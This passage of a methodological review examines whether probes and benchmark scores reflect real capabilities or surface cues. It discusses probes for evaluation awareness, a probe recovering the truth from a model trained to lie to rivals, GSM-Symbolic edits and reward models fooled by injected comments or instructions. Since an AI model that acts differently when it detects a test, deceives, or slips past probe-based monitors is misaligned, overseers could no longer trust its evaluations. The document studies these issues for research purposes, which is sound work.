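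Another difference was tone. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the chat messages in a formal academic style without changing their layout, the probe labelled about 0% of them as evaluation. When DeepSeek-V3 also gave them the benchmark layout, the figure was 88–91%. Tone therefore had very little effect compared with layout.

The rewriting also introduced an artefact, as DeepSeek-V3 had filled in answers in some of the new questions. If these answers had caused the false alarms, removing them should have lowered the false-alarm rate, but the rate rose from 55–70% to 94–95% for the multiple-choice rewrites.

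The casual evaluation prompts are the weakest part of the design. Devbunova describes them as a proxy, and the first line of a dialogue may contain no sign that it comes from a test. A person who saw only that line might also take it for ordinary conversation, so the 0% may not be much of an error.

The rewritten messages raise a similar problem. DeepSeek-V3 had instructions to keep the user's intent and not to mention an evaluation, but a question with four lettered options does look like a test, and few users write that way. If a prompt counts as an evaluation when a careful reader would conclude that it is one, the rewriting may have changed the correct label as well as the cue. The clearest conclusion is about the probe. Its score cannot show that the model recognises a prompt's purpose, because the layout alone can produce that score.

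### Retraining without the cue

Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. On held-out prompts, it labelled 98.5% of benchmark questions and 100% of MuTual lines as evaluation, compared with 0% of chat messages and 7.2% of rewritten ones. The share labelled as evaluation now changed by less than eight percentage points with format and by more than 90 with context.

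This probe did about as well as the first on ordinary benchmark questions and chat messages. The first probe's dependence on format was therefore a failure due to underspecification, as D'Amour and colleagues use the term.

But the second probe's results are themselves development scores, from a random 20% of the same data, and cues that identify the prompts' sources could explain them. All the deployment prompts came from ShareGPT, and DeepSeek-V3 had written every deployment prompt in benchmark format but none of the evaluation prompts. A probe that recognised MuTual's style of dialogue and distinguished DeepSeek-V3's phrasing from the original benchmarks' would score equally well without detecting anything about evaluation. The second probe's perfect score on lines that need not contain any sign of a test makes this explanation more plausible.

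Devbunova ran one test on other sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, which are collections of harmful requests that researchers use to check whether models refuse. Neither probe labelled any of 920 such prompts as evaluation, though all of them are evaluation prompts by Devbunova's definition, which goes by intent. They are a hard case because they are written to resemble requests from real users. A more direct test would leave a whole source, such as MuTual, out of training and then test on it.

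*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 matched pairs of prompts and evaluated on four other datasets. Each pair presents one task both as a user's request and as part of a test. The two versions are similar in length, style and topic, so a probe cannot easily use source or layout to tell them apart. They still differ in the wording that announces the test, and the probe may simply detect those words.

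### One wording among many

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines how much the choice of words matters. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a prompt as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. For each pair, Noël subtracted a model's average activations under the ordinary wording from those under the test wording. The result is a direction in activation space that serves as a probe, and a prompt's score is its position along that direction.

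Two directions built from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions built from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. What the probe picked up therefore depended far more on the wording than on the tasks.

The choice of wording can change a scientific conclusion. Researchers have used probes to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Noël measured how far the AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer of four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. This distance rose with model size under 21 pairs of wordings and fell under 15, and its correlation with size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. The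 results of two published studies that disagree about the direction of the trend both fall within that range.

Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores. Much more came from models responding differently to different wordings, and testing on more prompts cannot remove that variation. Noël estimates that comparing models would take about nine pairs of wordings, if the models really differ as much as published scores suggest. These estimates rest on only four models. In two other model families, the correlation was again sometimes positive and sometimes negative, but the effect sizes differed.

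Devbunova's probe experiment used a single model, so its result might not hold for other models. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 32 open models to classify Devbunova's prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491.

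An AUROC near 0.5 could mean that a model detects nothing, but a model that followed only the format would also score 0.5 if the four kinds of prompt were equally common, because it would be right on two kinds and wrong on the other two. The results for each kind of prompt suggest that these two models followed the format, since they did very well on evaluation prompts in benchmark format and got almost all the deployment prompts in that format wrong.

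Larger models may depend less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to explain why they judged a prompt to be a test. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models below five billion parameters and about 60% of those given by models of around 12 billion. But a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer.

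### A bad readout or missing information

When a probe fails on new data, the activations may no longer contain the information it needs, or they may contain it in a form that the probe cannot read. The difference matters to anyone who uses probes as monitors, as Google does to detect misuse of its Gemini models, because a new probe can help only if the activations still contain the information.

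Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a language model's answer is. They kept each test set fixed and changed only the source of the 1,800 training examples, so differences in performance on a test set cannot be due to harder questions or changed labels.

The score is 1 for a perfect ranking of answers by reliability, 0 for a random ranking and negative for one worse than random. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that read the model's middle layer scored 0.63 after training on examples from the same dataset as the test. It scored 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets and 0.32 after training on one dataset from a different task. The test activations were identical each time, so they still contained the information that had allowed a score of 0.63 when the probe scored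 0.32.

Stacey and colleagues found that linear probes also worked when trained and tested within each distribution separately. They conclude that the activations still contain the information, but that the relation between the two changes from one dataset to another. This is a concept shift if the activations are treated as the input.

A probe's development score was a poor indicator of how badly it would transfer. When trained on matching data, a probe on the final layer scored 0.54, only 0.09 below the one on the middle layer. When trained on several datasets for a different task, the final-layer probe scored −0.14, while the middle-layer probe scored 0.35.

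The evidence is weaker for long answers. The middle-layer probe scored only 0.32 on them even with matching training data, so there was less information to find. The scores also depended heavily on how correctness was measured. On biomedical questions, training on other datasets lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.04 when an automatic measure of factual consistency supplied the labels, and from 0.69 to 0.31 when another language model graded the answers for both training and testing. Some of the apparent loss of information may therefore come from the labels.

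A very low probe score can be evidence that the information is present. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a language model reads a secret value, 0 or 1, in its prompt and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B until it lied to rivals every time, then fitted a probe for the true value using only the conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006. A score this low means that the probe ranked the cases almost perfectly in reverse, so it is not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth.

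In conversations with allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the training labels could not determine which of the two the probe would follow. A probe that followed the answer would give reversed results in conversations with rivals. A second probe scored 1.000 on the same activations, but it was trained on labelled conversations with both allies and rivals, about twice as many examples in total. The prompt also stated the value, so the probe may have picked up a stored copy of the input rather than anything the model had worked out. The score therefore shows that the value could be recovered from the activations, but it doesn't show that the model used it.

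Fitting a new probe for each condition can also create differences that are not in the model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 variants of its instructions without changing its weights. Probes refitted to the ally conversations for each variant scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, whereas a single probe fitted under another instruction scored at least 0.875 on every variant. But a fixed probe is not always better. In a related task, where the model had to infer the value, a fixed probe fell to 0.282 while a refitted one reached 1.000.

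A refitted probe can also pick up a new cue. If it succeeds, something in the new activations predicts the label, but that may not be what the original probe used.

### Floors and ceilings

Even the best possible probe will score lower if the shifted inputs contain less information about its target, as the blurred images did in the earlier example. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes a way to account for this and tests it on a task where the amount of available information is known exactly.

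Garg trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. Study i reports an effect xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ², which is larger when the study is less precise. The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance τ² that the network never sees. If τ² were known, the right weight for each study would be

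wᵢ = 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

To weight the studies well, a network has to infer τ² from the scatter of the reported effects. To see whether the hidden states reflect this, Garg probed them for T = log Σwᵢ, a measure of the studies' combined precision.

Sampling noise made up a median of 31% of each study's total variance in the development data, and the shift raised that median to 71%. In the largest network, the probe's R², the share of the target's variance that its predictions explain, fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold across all the networks that had learned the task. Judging from these figures alone, the representation appears to have deteriorated.

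Garg's normalisation begins with a choice of simple information that the probe has to beat. Here it is O, the sampling variances alone. The full information, I, is everything the network receives, so it adds the reported effects. The next step is to calculate the highest R² that any predictor could reach from each:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)]/Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)]/Var(T)

Var(T) is the total variance of the target, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains once O is known. A probe can score below the floor, but only a score above it is evidence that the hidden states contain more than O. No probe can beat the ceiling, because the network computes its hidden states from I. The distance between the two is the headroom, and the last step is to find what share of it the probe recovers:

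share recovered = (probe R² − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

Garg generated the data from known equations, so numerical integration could give the floor and ceiling directly.

| Quantity | Development data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.012 | 0.092 |
| Ceiling | 0.822 | 0.466 |
| Headroom | 0.809 | 0.374 |
| Share recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe recovered about the same share of a much smaller headroom, so most of its drop reflects a loss of information in the data. The hidden states still contained most of the information that was available. Subtracting a baseline without dividing by the headroom would have been misleading. In a version with linear probes, the gain over the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom fell in nearly the same proportion.

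Headroom can shrink in two ways. The floor rises if the target comes to depend less on the hidden quantity. A study with a sampling variance of 0.1 has a weight of 10 if τ² is 0 and about 1.7 if τ² is 0.5, but with a sampling variance of 2 the two weights are 0.5 and 0.4, so τ² hardly matters. The ceiling falls if the inputs carry less information about the hidden quantity. When every study is noisy, the reported effects scatter widely whatever τ² is. In Garg's shift the ceiling fell by 0.36 and the floor rose by only 0.08, so most of the lost headroom came from the lower ceiling.

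The network may still have become worse at using the information. Its error on development data was within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator given τ², but on shifted data it was 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal estimator's. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the network has to infer τ² from inputs that now contain less information about it. Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without being given τ², so it is unclear how much of the gap a better network could close.

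For real language models the ceiling is usually unknown, but researchers can estimate a floor by training a simple classifier on the input text. Garg did this for published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes were 94–98% accurate, but a classifier that counted short word sequences in the conversation reached 92–98%. The probes' scores therefore give little evidence that the model represents these attributes beyond what is obvious from the text.

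A distribution shift can make a good probe score more informative, because it may lower the score that a text classifier can reach. Garg also examined probes that detect whether a statement is true. On comparisons of numbers, a text classifier did almost as well as a perfect probe. On statements about Spanish–English translations, a text classifier trained on the number comparisons fell to chance, while the published probes reached 97%. Wording specific to the training statements cannot easily explain the probes' score.

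The same check weakens a result that seems to show an evaluation signal independent of format. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded prompts, even where the rewording cut a model's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. But Noël found that word counts alone separate the original prompts with an AUROC of 0.993, which leaves a probe almost no room to do better. The testing prompts are multiple-choice questions with words such as "choice", while the deployment prompts are real requests with words such as "write" and "message". The rewording may have removed some of these words, so the probe's score would be more informative if compared with a word-count baseline calculated on the reworded prompts.

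## Tests that edit existing inputs

A crossed design needs inputs for every combination of cue and concept, and some of these are hard to find or write. It is easier to take items from an existing test, edit each one slightly, and compare a model's answers before and after. Because the two versions are nearly identical, any difference in the results must come from the edit or from chance. The researcher must still rule out chance and make sure that the edit changed nothing else that matters.

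### Two kinds of edit

Some edits, such as a paraphrase, a new name or a different layout, don't change the correct answer. A model that has learned the task should answer as before, so a different answer suggests that the model relied on the original wording or layout. Other edits, such as new numbers or an altered condition, do change the correct answer. A model that still gives the original answer has either ignored part of the question or recalled the answer from training.

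*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) uses a problem much like this one: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. How many does he have?

| Edit | Effect on the answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 190 |
| Oliver becomes Amara and the kiwis become plums | Keeps it | 190 |
| Added: five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | Keeps it | 190 |
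| 44 becomes 46 | Changes it | 196 |
| Added: he gives away five of Sunday's kiwis | Changes it | 185 |

Suppose one model gives the published answer to any question it recognises, and another subtracts any number in an added sentence. The first model answers 190 every time, so it passes both edits that keep the answer and fails both that change it. The second answers 185 to both questions with an added sentence, so it fails the one about small kiwis and passes the one about giving kiwis away. A test therefore needs both kinds of edit to catch both models. The two added sentences also form a small crossed design, since both mention five kiwis but only one changes the total.

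The wrong answer itself can be evidence. When 44 becomes 46, an answer of 190 suggests recall, while 195 suggests a slip in arithmetic.

A model may recall the answer to a well-known problem instead of working it out. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three language models for the answers to 250 published grade-school problems before the models had written out any reasoning. In English, about a fifth of these immediate answers were right. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to memorisation and partly to calculation inside the network. Editing a problem so that its answer changes can help separate the two, because a memorised answer will then be wrong.

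### The GSM-Symbolic experiment

GSM8K is a public collection of about 8,000 grade-school word problems, of which 1,319 form the test set. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the test questions had leaked into training data. They turned 100 of these questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables and restricting the values, for example so that the answer is a whole number. They generated 50 variants from each template and arranged the resulting 5,000 questions in 50 sets, each containing one variant from each template.

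They tested 25 models on the sets, from open models with two billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Every prompt began with eight worked examples. The scores are out of date now that far stronger models have appeared, but the dispute over how to interpret them applies to any test of this kind.

Mirzadeh and colleagues report that for 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 questions was on the high side of the scores on the 50 sets. Scores also varied between sets, and Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. Changing only the names left accuracy close to the original level, while changing the numbers lowered it more. Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that the models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated solution steps from their training data.

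Most of the models kept more than four-fifths of their original accuracy on questions with new numbers. A model that had only stored the published answers would get almost all of these questions wrong, so these models did more than memorize. They may still get some extra help from having seen the originals. The evidence for that is a drop of a few points, so it matters whether chance could produce a drop of that size.

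### The dispute over significance

The small model Phi-3-mini got 85% of the original questions right and averaged 80.7% on the 50 sets, with a standard deviation of 2.94 points between sets. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test to check whether the average of the 50 scores differed from a fixed number, here 85%. The standard error of that average is 2.94/√50, or about 0.42 points. The drop of 4.3 points is more than ten times as large, so it looks highly significant. The same test showed significant drops for nearly all the models in the study.

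Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, objected that the test ignores the uncertainty in the original score. As Mirzadeh and colleagues report in their revised paper, the three proposed a two-sample z-test, which treats both scores as estimates:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ is the accuracy on the n₁ original questions and p₂ is the accuracy on the n₂ variants. For Phi-3-mini, the 100 original questions alone contribute a standard error of 3.6 points. The resulting z is about 1.2, well below the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

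The same point follows without a formal test. If the original questions are no easier than the variants, they are effectively another set of 100. Phi-3-mini's score on them was about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and if the scores follow a normal distribution, about 7% of sets will score at least that high. The gap between the best and worst sets is no more surprising, because with a standard deviation of three points, the best and worst of 50 sets should typically be about 13 points apart.

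In the revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that an ideal reasoner does not answer by chance. For example, a pupil who has mastered grade-school but not high-school mathematics scores exactly ten every time on a test with ten questions of each kind, whereas a model that gives the pupil a 50% chance on each question predicts scores that vary. By this standard, a language model should answer a question and every version of it with new names correctly, or fail them all, which Gemma2-9B did not do.

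That reply shows that the model is inconsistent, but not that it does worse on variants than on originals, as it would if it relied on the published questions. A model with a 5% chance of getting any question wrong, original or variant, would also be inconsistent. Its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, but on average it would do no better on the originals.

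### Fifty versions of one question

The 5,000 variants provide less information than 5,000 unrelated questions would, because a model that can solve one version of a question can usually solve the others. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and checked how often all versions of a question had the same result. The most consistent model, Gemma-2-27B, got all 51 versions right or all 51 wrong on 56 of the 100 questions. The least consistent model did so on ten.

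Mirzadeh and colleagues' own figures give a rough idea of how much information the variants contain. If all the questions were equally hard for Phi-3-mini, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of √(0.807 × 0.193/100), or 3.9 points. The actual figure was 2.9, because every set has the same mix of easy and hard questions. The ratio of the two variances gives the correlation ρ between the results on two versions of one question:

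ρ = 1 − (2.94/3.95)² ≈ 0.45

The usual formula for repeated measurements then gives the number of unrelated questions that would be equally informative:

5,000 / [1 + (50 − 1)ρ] ≈ 220

The 5,000 variants are therefore equivalent to about 220 separate questions as evidence of how well Phi-3-mini handles grade-school problems in general. A comparison between originals and variants is limited mainly because each original question exists only once. Using more of the 1,319 test questions would improve that comparison, but writing 500 variants of each original would hardly help.

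Długosz and colleagues built this structure into their analysis. Their model predicts the probability p that a language model gets a given version of question j right:

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + bV + uⱼ

V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, so b measures the effect of being a variant. The random effect uⱼ gives each question its own difficulty. To see how much b could vary by chance, they refitted the model 2,000 times, each time drawing 100 questions at random with replacement and keeping all versions of a question together.

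When tested individually, 8 of the 20 language models had a significant drop. But 20 tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average even if no model has really changed. After correction for this, only phi-2's drop, from 60% to 39.7%, was still significant. Phi-3-mini dropped 1.3 points (p = 0.71).

Their reproduction also casts doubt on some of the original scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues report a 24-point drop for Gemma-7B, but Długosz and colleagues found a drop of 0.3 points. Długosz and colleagues suggest that model versions or small details of the prompt may explain such differences, but in this case the original table may simply contain the instruction-tuned model's score twice. It gives Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version the same score on the variants, 25.6%, although they scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. In the reproduction, they scored 47.7% and 22.8%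 on the variants. Four other pairs of models in the original table also have identical scores on the variants.

There may be a real effect even though most single models showed no significant drop. In the reproduction, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Chance would almost never produce such agreement if the models' results were independent, but they are not, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to be easier than the variants, all the models will tend to drop together.

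### Larger numbers

The original questions may have been easier because their numbers were smaller. Mirzadeh and colleagues had to widen the ranges of some numbers to get enough variants from each template. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found that those in the variants were systematically larger. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was a highly significant 12 percentage points.

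Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this possibility. They extracted the calculations from the answers of one version of Gemma2-9B and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. They concluded that the new numbers were still within the range that models handle well. But if a question takes four calculations and a single mistake spoils the answer, the model would get 95.7% of questions right on GSM8K and 93.4% on the variants, and that difference of more than two points is a sizeable part of a typical drop.

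Długosz and colleagues added a second term to their model to separate the effect of larger numbers from the effect of being a variant. The term is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a question, so it rises by one when a number is multiplied by ten. With this term included, four of the eight significant drops lost significance, even before correction for multiple tests.

Phi-2's drop remained after that adjustment but disappeared when the model wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. It then scored 63% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants with one prompt, and 66% and 63.8% with another. Długosz and colleagues conclude that phi-2's weakness is arithmetic. The model also left many questions unanswered under the original prompt but not under the others, so arithmetic may not be the whole explanation.

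For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no explanation other than patterns learned from training data, partly because the drop was significant only with the original prompt. That evidence is weaker than it appears, because Gemma-2-9B dropped 7.9 points with the original prompt and 5.5 points with a reworded one, and a test based on 100 original questions often misses a 5.5-point drop.

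The reworded prompts had a much larger effect on another model, Llama-3-8B. It got 55% of the original questions right with the original prompt. On the same questions, it got 21% when the eight worked examples used a different style of explanation, and 16% when they also listed the given quantities under headings. Many of its responses were empty, so most of the drop probably came from failing to answer in the new format, which can't be seen from accuracy alone.

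### An irrelevant sentence

Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested models on GSM-NoOp, a version in which they added a sentence that looks relevant but should not affect the answer, like the one about small kiwis. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on the ordinary variants and 63.1% with the added sentences, o1-preview scored 92.7% and 77.4%, and Phi-3-mini scored 80.7% and 18%. The standard deviations between sets were about five points or less, so noise cannot explain these drops, and neither can larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine this version, so their criticism does not apply to these figures.

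In many of the mistakes, the model used the irrelevant number in its calculation. Both o1-mini and Llama-3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. When a question mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before, o1-preview took 10% off the current prices. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had mostly seen problems in which every number matters. The assumption that every number matters is narrow because it holds for almost all school exercises but fails elsewhere. Putting eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, all without the irrelevant sentence, did not generally fix the problem, although some weaker models improved a lot.

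Some of the added sentences are less clearly irrelevant than the one about kiwis. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader might wonder why the question mentions it. If the addition changes what a reasonable person would take the question to mean, the edit no longer preserves the answer. Testing the questions on people would show how many have this problem.

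Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested relevant additions, adding one or two clauses that changed the answer, such as a further price reduction for long phone calls. Most models' accuracy fell steeply, but this is hard to interpret because the questions also took more work to solve. But o1-preview scored 95.4% with one added clause and 94% with two, so it could use new conditions. Its difficulty with irrelevant clauses was in recognising that it should leave them out.

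A model that tends to use irrelevant numbers has a real defect, but it can still be reasoning. Even with an irrelevant sentence added, o1-preview answered more than three-quarters of the questions correctly, and it could not have recited published answers because the questions used new numbers.

### Edited inputs for reward models

If a reward model relies on a cue, a model trained with it may learn to produce that cue. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested ten leading reward models on edited versions of RewardBench, a standard benchmark. Each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and the reward model is right if it scores the better response higher. Guessing would be right half the time.

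None of the 28 edits should change which response is better. Some insert the text into a fixed template, some imitate everyday noise such as typing errors, and some apply only to code, mathematics or safety questions. Most edits to a response apply equally to both responses. Quotation marks around a response might justify a lower score, for instance, but adding them to both should not change which one ranks higher. The table shows the model that was harmed most by each of several edits.

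| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Comment "bad" on each line of the better code and "good" on each line of the worse code | 96% | 10% |
| Add the other response's code after the end of each program, where it never runs | 93% | 15% |
| Shift every letter of the prompt by two places in the alphabet | 92% | 19% |
| Put the better response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 87% | 44% |
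| Exchange the answer formats of the two mathematical solutions | 95% | 73% |

The first edit produced the largest drop. As a control, Wu and colleagues put "bad" on every line of both programs, and the same model scored 90%. The comments alone therefore did little harm, and the model was responding to the difference between the two programs' comments. As with HANS, the first edit's score was far enough below chance to suggest that the model relied on a cue. It is less clear that this reliance comes from overfitting. The comments don't change what the program does, but a human reviewer might also hesitate over a program whose author had marked every line as bad.

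The last edit is the clearest test of a known cue. In RewardBench, the better mathematical solution always has its final answer in a box, and the worse one has it under a heading. A reward model can therefore score well by preferring boxes. Swapping the two formats puts the box on the worse solution without changing the mathematics. If the model follows the format in a random share *w* of comparisons and ranks the solutions on their merits in the rest, its accuracy drops by 100 × *w* points. The model with the largest drop lost about 23 points, so on this assumption it followed the format in about 23% of comparisons. Another model lost nothing, which suggests that the swap did not make the items harder in general.

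Paraphrasing had a smaller effect, with drops of 8 to 16 points for most of the models. It is also less certain to preserve the ranking of the two responses. Wu and colleagues had another language model rewrite the prompt and both responses, and they note that such edits do not strictly guarantee the same meaning. Even a faithful paraphrase can remove the reason for preferring one response, for example if that response was better written. Some of the drop may therefore occur because the paraphrase lost information or changed which response is correct.

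These drops also change how models rank. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one most accurate on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response y and its paraphrase ỹ. Given a prompt x and a human score s, the training minimises the average of

[R(x, y) − s]² + α[R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ)]²

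where R is the model's score and α, set to 10, determines how much consistency counts. On ordinary conversations, accuracy on edited items rose from 78.3% to 82.6%, while accuracy on the original items fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. Simply adding the paraphrases as extra training examples raised accuracy on edited items only to 80.8%, so the second term had an effect beyond that of more data. The benefit extended to edits that look nothing like paraphrases.

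The standard model may have gained some of its accuracy from wording that the paraphrases removed, which would explain the lower score on original items, although the extra constraint could also have made training less accurate in other ways. On safety questions, the drop shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points, but this was not an improvement, because accuracy fell on both original and edited items and the drop was smaller only because it started from a lower score.

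The more consistent reward model also gave better results than the standard one when Wu and colleagues used it to choose the best of 64 responses or to select training examples for another model. A language model acting as judge preferred its results in up to 59% of comparisons.

### Results on newer models

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 edits to problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. None of the edits changes the answer. The mildest edits insert "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Others reverse the words, interleave two problems letter by letter or write the text back and forth across a grid. If an edit needs decoding, the prompt explains the rule.

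Of the eight models Golikov and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had average drops of only 3% and 8%. Five open models did much worse, with average drops of up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 52%, but the researchers attribute this to refusals. They suspect that Claude's safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to manipulate the model. The average counts a refusal as a wrong answer, even though a refusal isn't evidence about the model's mathematical ability.

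Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning has overfit to the standard format of problems. The milder edits do not support this well, since all the models did fairly well when the vocabulary changed. The large drops came from edits that break words into separate characters or rearrange the text, which add the task of decoding the problem. Language models read text in chunks of several characters, so after these edits a model may fail to recover the problem and never reach the mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The problems and their answers were the same, so the difference must lie in the decoding. Responses also had a length limit, and a model that reached it because of the decoding got no credit.

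The researchers tried to remove this complication by giving the models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. All the open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. This weakness in handling long contexts might explain some of the failures on encoded problems, which also require a lot of preliminary work. The result does not support the claim that the models depend on the usual format, because every problem had that format.

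*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) updates the evidence on slight edits more directly. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, on 1,000 of the GSM-Symbolic variants and their original questions. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy was 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the variants, a drop of 1.3 points. With two methods that had the model write code, accuracy dropped by 1.7 and 1.4 points. The three methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.096), but that test does not address whether the drop itself is real.

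Counting changes in both directions is more informative. When reasoning in words, the model got 18 questions wrong after the edit that it had got right before, and 5 right that it had got wrong. If the 1,000 pairs were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1% of the time. But the pairs come from 100 templates, about ten from each, so a few difficult templates could account for most of the 18. For example, the code-writing methods almost always solved the original version of one question about corn and cannoli, but failed 9 of its 11 variants in the sample. That question may account for nearly a third of the 31 failures that one of these methods added.

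The small drop could also be an underestimate. The GSM-Symbolic variants were public before the model's training cutoff, as Kutakh notes, so the model may have seen them as well as the originals. In that case, both scores would be inflated and the difference between them would shrink.

At accuracies this high, mistakes in the answer key also matter. One question asks how much it costs to fill a 111-foot flower bed with plants that are 12 inches wide and 1.5 feet apart, if the gardener already owns 17 plants and each new one costs $6. All three methods failed every instance of this question, giving answers of about $162 when the reference answer was $342. Kutakh interprets this as a failure of understanding but acknowledges that the problem may be flawed. The reference answer appears to come from dividing 111 by 1.5, which leaves no room for the plants. Allowing 2.5 feet for each plant and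 its gap gives $162, but the last plant needs no gap after it, so the exact answer is $168.

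## Test sets rebuilt from the original source

An edited question keeps most of the original, so a model that has seen the original may still have an advantage. To avoid this, researchers can repeat the procedure that produced a benchmark and test existing models on the new items without retraining them. No developer has tuned a model against these items, and a model trained earlier is unlikely to have memorised them. If the two tests are otherwise equivalent, a lower score on the new one means the old score was inflated. Making them equivalent is hard because people have to find or write the new items and decide which ones to keep.

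### Three gaps

Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and split the resulting drop into three parts. Let A_S be a model's accuracy on the original test set S, and A_D its accuracy on the distribution D that S came from. A_S′ and A_D′ are the same quantities for the new test set. Then

A_S − A_S′ = (A_S − A_D) + (A_D − A_D′) + (A_D′ − A_S′)

The adaptivity gap, A_S − A_D, is how much repeated tuning against S has inflated the old score. The distribution gap, A_D − A_D′, is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images, including a difference in difficulty. The generalisation gap, A_D′ − A_S′, is the sampling error of the new set. With 10,000 new images, even a 99.99% confidence interval for this error extends no more than two points either way.

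Measuring either the adaptivity gap or the distribution gap requires knowing a model's accuracy on D, and nobody has fresh images from D. A 12-point drop for a single model could therefore come from adaptivity alone, distribution shift alone or any mixture of the two. Recht and colleagues tried to separate them by comparing many models from a decade of research.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

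CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 very small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million web images filed under keywords. Recht and colleagues returned to that collection and matched the original mix of keywords within each class, because the keywords can be quite specific. The most common one for aeroplanes is "stealth bomber". One researcher took the role of the students who had picked the original images and chose about 9,000 candidates. Another took the role of the original researchers and rejected unclear ones. They drew 2,000 images from the rest, leaving out near-copies of CIFAR-10 images, and ran no classifier on the images until the set was finished.

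For ImageNet, the researchers returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr and considered only photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw 48 photographs at a time and selected those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers mixed in some original ImageNet photographs to get selection frequencies for those too. They then chose ten new photographs for each of the 1,000 classes so that the selection frequencies matched those of the originals.

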